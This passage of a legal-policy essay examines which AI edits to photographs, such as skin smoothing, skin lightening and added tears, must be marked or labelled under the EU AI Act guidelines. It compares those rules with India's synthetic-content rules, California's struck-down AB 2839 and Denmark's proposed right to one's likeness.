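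The Commission is stricter about goods. One of its examples of a deep fake is an AI-generated picture of a product that makes it look more appealing than it is in real life. An advertiser who used AI to generate a juicier hamburger would need a label, but might not need one for smoothing the skin of the woman eating it. This distinction makes some sense when customers are buying the hamburger, but not in an advertisement for face cream, where the woman's skin is the evidence that the product works and smoothing it is hardly a harmless cosmetic edit.

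### Smoothed skin, lightened skin and added tears

Suppose the hospital's communications office uses an AI editor on Marta's portrait and publishes the result on its website. The guidelines would probably treat three possible edits like this:

| Edit | Hidden mark from the provider? | Visible label from the hospital? |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly smoother skin | Probably not | Probably not |
| Much lighter skin | Yes | Probably |
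| Tears on her cheeks | Almost certainly | Almost certainly |

Light smoothing is clearly a cosmetic edit. Heavy smoothing that takes twenty years off her face looks more like a substantial facial modification, but the guidelines don't specify where one becomes the other. Whether an edit needs a label can also depend on how the picture is used. If the hospital's lawyer submits, as a record of that week, the portrait with her dark circles removed, the edit affects exactly what the court is trying to find out. The lawyer should then label it, even if the provider didn't have to mark it.

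Lightened skin is the clearest of the three for the provider because the guidelines explicitly mention it. They exempt minor lightening of a photo but not a change to a person's skin colour, much like the difference between correcting the ward's yellow light and changing Marta's complexion. The hospital might still argue that the lighter skin is a cosmetic enhancement and needs no visible label. That argument is weak because the Commission's exemption depends on the effect on viewers, and patients who saw the picture would form a false belief about what their nurse looks like.

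Adding tears changes the picture's meaning and shows Marta crying when she didn't. The White House made this edit to the photo of Nekima Levy Armstrong. Its "meme" defence would be weak under the guidelines, because the Commission treats false appearance as an objective matter, whether or not the person who posted the picture meant to deceive anyone. The Commission also doesn't judge by an average viewer. It may be enough that the picture would mislead children or elderly people, if the deployer can foresee that they will see it. That would include the grandparents whose confusion amused the consultant Zach Henry.

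The rules are lighter for satire, but a deployer must still disclose a satirical deep fake, in a way that doesn't spoil the work. The satire must also be evident to viewers. Where a picture both informs and entertains, the Commission wants the ordinary label. A realistic arrest photo with a caption naming a real charge would probably need one. The White House posted its picture before the duty began, and a European regulator would have had little hope of collecting a fine from the American government anyway. Neither fact would protect a ministry in an EU country that did the same today.

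The duty applies regardless of intent, so identity drift can trigger it too. Rhiannon Morgan's employer apparently wanted only to rearrange some pictures for a newsletter. The resulting smoothing might pass as cosmetic on most faces, but it erased a medical condition from hers, so an EU employer in the same position would have a hard time calling it insignificant. The employer could comply, however, only if someone noticed the change.

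### Who has to label, and what a label leaves unsettled

The duty to label doesn't apply to people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes. The Commission's examples include deep fakes of members of one's own household, and even deep fakes that people make in a personal capacity and spread on social media. Under the AI Act, Dan doesn't have to label his drunken version of Marta, even if he posts it publicly without the caption. The X user who had Grok "fix" Katie Piper's face would also be exempt.

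In the guidelines' example, a family that puts deep fakes on a Christmas card needn't label the card, but the provider of the tool must still mark the pictures. Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity also counts as a professional, so the account owner who said he made good money from fake Down syndrome videos would have to label them if he posted them for viewers in the EU.

In a business, the labelling duty falls on the deployer, meaning whoever controls the use of the AI. Individual employees aren't deployers themselves. A company that commissions a poster but takes no part in deciding how its advertising agency uses AI isn't a deployer either, so the agency is responsible. A hospital in that position could truthfully tell Marta that it had broken no labelling rule.

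Social media platforms that only host other people's pictures aren't deployers under the AI Act. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to reduce certain risks to society, and lists prominently marking misleading pictures as one way to do so. That law covers pictures altered by any technique, so a platform might still be expected to mark the picture if someone painted the tears by hand, even though the AI Act wouldn't apply.

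In practice, platforms leave many of these pictures unlabeled. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used the Commission's guidelines to classify 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Of the posts they identified as deep fakes on sensitive subjects, platforms had labeled only 33%. We can learn little about retouching from this figure, because the researchers counted a picture as generated or manipulated only when they saw clear signs of it, and so would have classed a photo of a well-smoothed cheek as genuine.

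They also posted 17 wholly AI-generated pictures and videos across the four platforms, which labelled 36 of the 59 resulting uploads. When they downloaded the posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools could read. A viewer who doubts a post may therefore find that the provider's mark is missing.

The Commission also states that labelling a deep fake doesn't make it lawful, and that a label shouldn't influence the decision on whether the content is illegal. If the picture shows an identifiable living person, the deployer needs a legal basis under data protection law for using that person's data, and must respect any rights national law gives them over their image. The hospital could publish the photo of Marta with lightened skin and label it perfectly without having asked her. The AI Act treats sexual images differently. Since 2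 December 2026, the EU has banned AI "nudification" apps rather than requiring their users to add a label.

### How beauty filters dropped out of the Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice explains how providers and deployers can meet these duties. For a few months, it seemed the code would also specify which small edits count.

The first draft, published in December 2025 and reproduced in the European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025), divided content into "fully AI-generated" and "AI-assisted". The second class covered edits that affect meaning, factual accuracy or emotional tone. Its examples included modified faces, "beauty filters that change perceived age and/or emotional tone" and colour adjustments that change the contextual meaning, such as changes to skin tone. The draft's general term for such edits was "seemingly small AI-alterations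 that change the context".

By March, the drafters had "completely removed" the distinction between AI-generated and AI-assisted content, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). The Commission described the new draft as simpler, more flexible and less burdensome for signatories. The drafters left questions of scope to the guidelines, which the Commission was preparing at the same time.

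The labelling measures in the final text of the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* cover how a label should look and where it should go. The main element is the acronym "AI", which viewers must be able to see without clicking on anything, so a deployer couldn't rely on a notice inside a menu, which is where Meta put its label for edited pictures. The Code also encourages but doesn't require deployers to add a second layer of information describing what the AI changed, and it gives the example of a note that a face has been altered. That would help viewers far more than the acronym alone.

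The guidelines restored only part of the dropped list. They kept skin colour as an example for providers, but they don't name beauty filters, and the idea that a filter matters when it changes someone's apparent age appears only in a remark about actors. The draft list gave retouchers something definite to check, which the term "cosmetic adjustments" doesn't, because its meaning depends on context. There was still a reasonable case for dropping the list, since a named example can cover harmless pictures. A filter that makes a teenager look 22 instead of 17 on her own profile, for instance, isn't an obvious target for a law about deception.

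In *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, Sekwenz (2026) examines the second draft and counts beauty filters among the borderline cases that need finer categories than "real" and "fake". She argues that the question should be whether AI materially changes what the content communicates, not whether someone used AI at all. The final guidelines largely take that approach, but they don't supply the finer categories.

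### Is "substantial" defined now?

Before this guidance existed, Meding and Sorge criticised the Act for exempting edits that don't "substantially" alter a picture without explaining what that means. Their criticism has three parts, and the guidelines address some better than others.

Meding and Sorge read the exception as applying if either the data or the meaning stays substantially the same. Adding a pistol to a photo would then be exempt because it changes so little of the data, and so would the tears. They wanted legislators to delete the reference to data. The Commission instead treats an alteration as substantial if it significantly changes either one. This is also the more natural reading of the sentence, just as someone who promises not to damage the car or the garage breaks that promise by damaging only the garage.

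Under the Commission's version, a tool that redraws the whole photo could count as altering it substantially even when asked only to remove a speck of dust, because it changes nearly all the data. The separate exception for standard editing should cover this case, since it lists dust removal. A cautious provider can also avoid the question by marking every picture its editor returns. But viewers then can't tell from the mark whether the editor removed dust or changed someone's complexion, which is the same problem that annoyed photographers on Instagram.

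The second difficult case was Google's Best Take, which swaps faces between group photos taken seconds apart. Panoramas also combine several shots and are generally accepted, but Meding and Sorge doubted that Best Take was standard editing because it deliberately alters particular parts of the picture, chosen by facial expression. The Commission's guidelines don't mention the feature, but their examples of edits that need a mark include replaced faces and composites that change how people are represented. Those examples point to the same conclusion, though Google could argue that the Commission didn't mean to include replacing a person's face with their own from a photo taken seconds earlier.

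The guidelines make the least progress on the third part, the meaning of "substantial". They call an alteration substantial if the system has manipulated the content "significantly", which restates the term without defining it. They then list factors to weigh, including the type of media and any effect on meaning, style or intent, and call for a case-by-case assessment. The examples are also circular. A "substantial facial modification" needs a mark and a "non-substantive" cosmetic edit doesn't, but this doesn't settle whether narrowing someone's nose is substantial.

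Some vagueness is unavoidable, because no list could cover every change to a face and a rule based on exact measurements would be absurd. Courts regularly apply words like "reasonable", and Meding and Sorge expected judges to work out what "standard editing" means. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, so a company that relies on the guidelines takes some risk.

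Rijsbosch and colleagues' audit gives a rough idea of how well the guidelines work. The researchers found that the guidelines often gave no concrete guidance for the variety of posts on social media, so they had to write extra rules. On the main questions, pairs of researchers agreed on 79% to 98% of posts. After allowing for agreement by chance, their scores were 0.59 to 0.69, where 1 would be perfect. That is respectable for three specialists who had practised together. But most of the posts were much easier to judge than a photo with a slightly smoothed cheek, and a hospital's communications office would have to apply the guidelines without a codebook.

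### India's exemption for good-faith editing

India's rules on synthetic content took effect on 20 February 2026. They cover pictures, sound and video created or altered by computer that appear "real, authentic or true". The definition, quoted by the law firm Fox Mandal, also requires that the content portray a person or event in a way that viewers are likely to find indistinguishable from a real one. All three edits to Marta's portrait would meet that description.

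The exemption therefore largely determines which edits the rules cover. An October 2025 draft was broader, and according to Mondaq, a site that publishes legal commentary, the government narrowed it after hearing objections. The final rules exempt "routine or good-faith editing", which, according to the law firm Freshfields, includes formatting, technical corrections and colour adjustment. The exemption applies only if the edit does not materially alter or misrepresent the substance, context or meaning of the original.

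Motive seems to matter only slightly more in India than in the EU, because even an edit made in good faith must not materially misrepresent the person. A retoucher who sincerely believes lighter skin is more flattering acts in good faith but still misrepresents the person in the photo. Her motive might help in a doubtful case, such as removing a pimple or slightly slimming a jaw. India's "materially" is also no more precise than the EU's "substantially".

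India places the main duties on online services, which must ensure that permitted synthetic content carries a clear label and traceable metadata. *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026), a news agency report from August, describes these duties as in force and adds that services now have three hours, instead of 36, to remove unlawful content after being notified. A platform rarely has the source image, so it can't easily tell whether an edit was routine, and a short deadline doesn't encourage it to check.

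Jha (2026), in *Youth Congress moves Delhi High Court alleging Meta using Rahul Gandhi's name*, reports that an official of the opposition party's youth wing has asked the court to review the law that requires platforms to use automated tools to find and block content. The official alleges that Meta has been blocking posts by treating the opposition leader's name and photos as keywords.

### California's exclusion of minor changes

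In 2024, California prohibited people from maliciously distributing materially deceptive pictures or recordings of candidates around elections. The law, AB 2839, exempted media with "only minor modifications" that don't significantly change the perceived contents or meaning. The law's examples of such modifications were changes to brightness or contrast and the removal of background noise.

This is arguably the clearest of the definitions, because it depends on what viewers perceive, not how much data changed. It still wouldn't have settled a dispute over a photo that darkened a candidate's skin. His opponents could call the edit a change of brightness, and he could reply that it altered what voters perceived. The law also required that the candidate be shown doing or saying something he hadn't, and having darker skin or a longer beard is neither. An edit that added tears would have qualified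 more easily, if it was likely to damage the candidate's reputation or chances of election.

The law had little time to produce such disputes because Christopher Kohls, who had parodied a Kamala Harris campaign ad, sued at once. A federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A companion law that required large platforms to remove or label such content was struck down the same month, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

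California's law excluded minor edits, but that didn't help it in court because the judge objected to how it treated major ones. It restricted political speech based on its content and required even parody to carry a disclaimer, in lettering so large that it would have filled Kohls's screen. The EU also requires disclosure for satire, but lets the maker choose a form that doesn't ruin the joke. Similar flexibility might have made California's law less clumsy, though an American court could still have objected to forcing satirists to label their work.

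### Denmark's proposed right to a likeness

A publisher who alters a person's face can comply with the EU and Indian rules by telling the audience. In 2025, Denmark's government proposed requiring the publisher to get the person's consent first. Its amendment to the Copyright Act would protect people against realistic, digitally generated imitations of their physical characteristics, including appearance and voice. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (2026), a survey of misinformation law from November, still describes the amendment as a proposal and notes that it would be the first law against deepfakes to give individuals exclusive control over their features as intellectual property.

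| Rules | Small edits left out | Who has the main duty | Does the subject's consent matter? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, marking | Standard editing and insubstantial changes | Provider of the tool | No | In force |
| EU, labelling | Changes that hardly affect viewers' judgement | Professional user | No | In force |
| India | Routine or good-faith editing that keeps the meaning | Online services | Not for the label | In force, partly under challenge |
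| California, AB 2839 | Minor changes that keep the perceived meaning | Distributor | No | Struck down in August 2025 |
| Denmark | No list of edits, but only realistic imitations count | Whoever shares the imitation | Yes | Proposal in November 2026 |

Of these, the Danish proposal comes closest to the dignity argument. It would apply even to an imitation that everyone knows is fake, so neither Dan's caption nor the fact that he made the picture for fun would excuse it. The government's draft extended protection to 50 years after death, which would give Marta's family some say over a stranger's grinning version of her father. It also allowed for caricature, satire and parody, as any such right must to prevent politicians from using it against cartoonists.

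It is unclear how the law would treat a small edit. A genuine photograph of Marta with a narrower nose is not obviously a "digitally generated imitation" of her. If a retoucher narrowed the nose by hand, most of the picture would still be a record of her. But an instruction-guided editor redraws her whole face, so a court could reasonably call the result an imitation, even if the instruction was only to repaint the wall.
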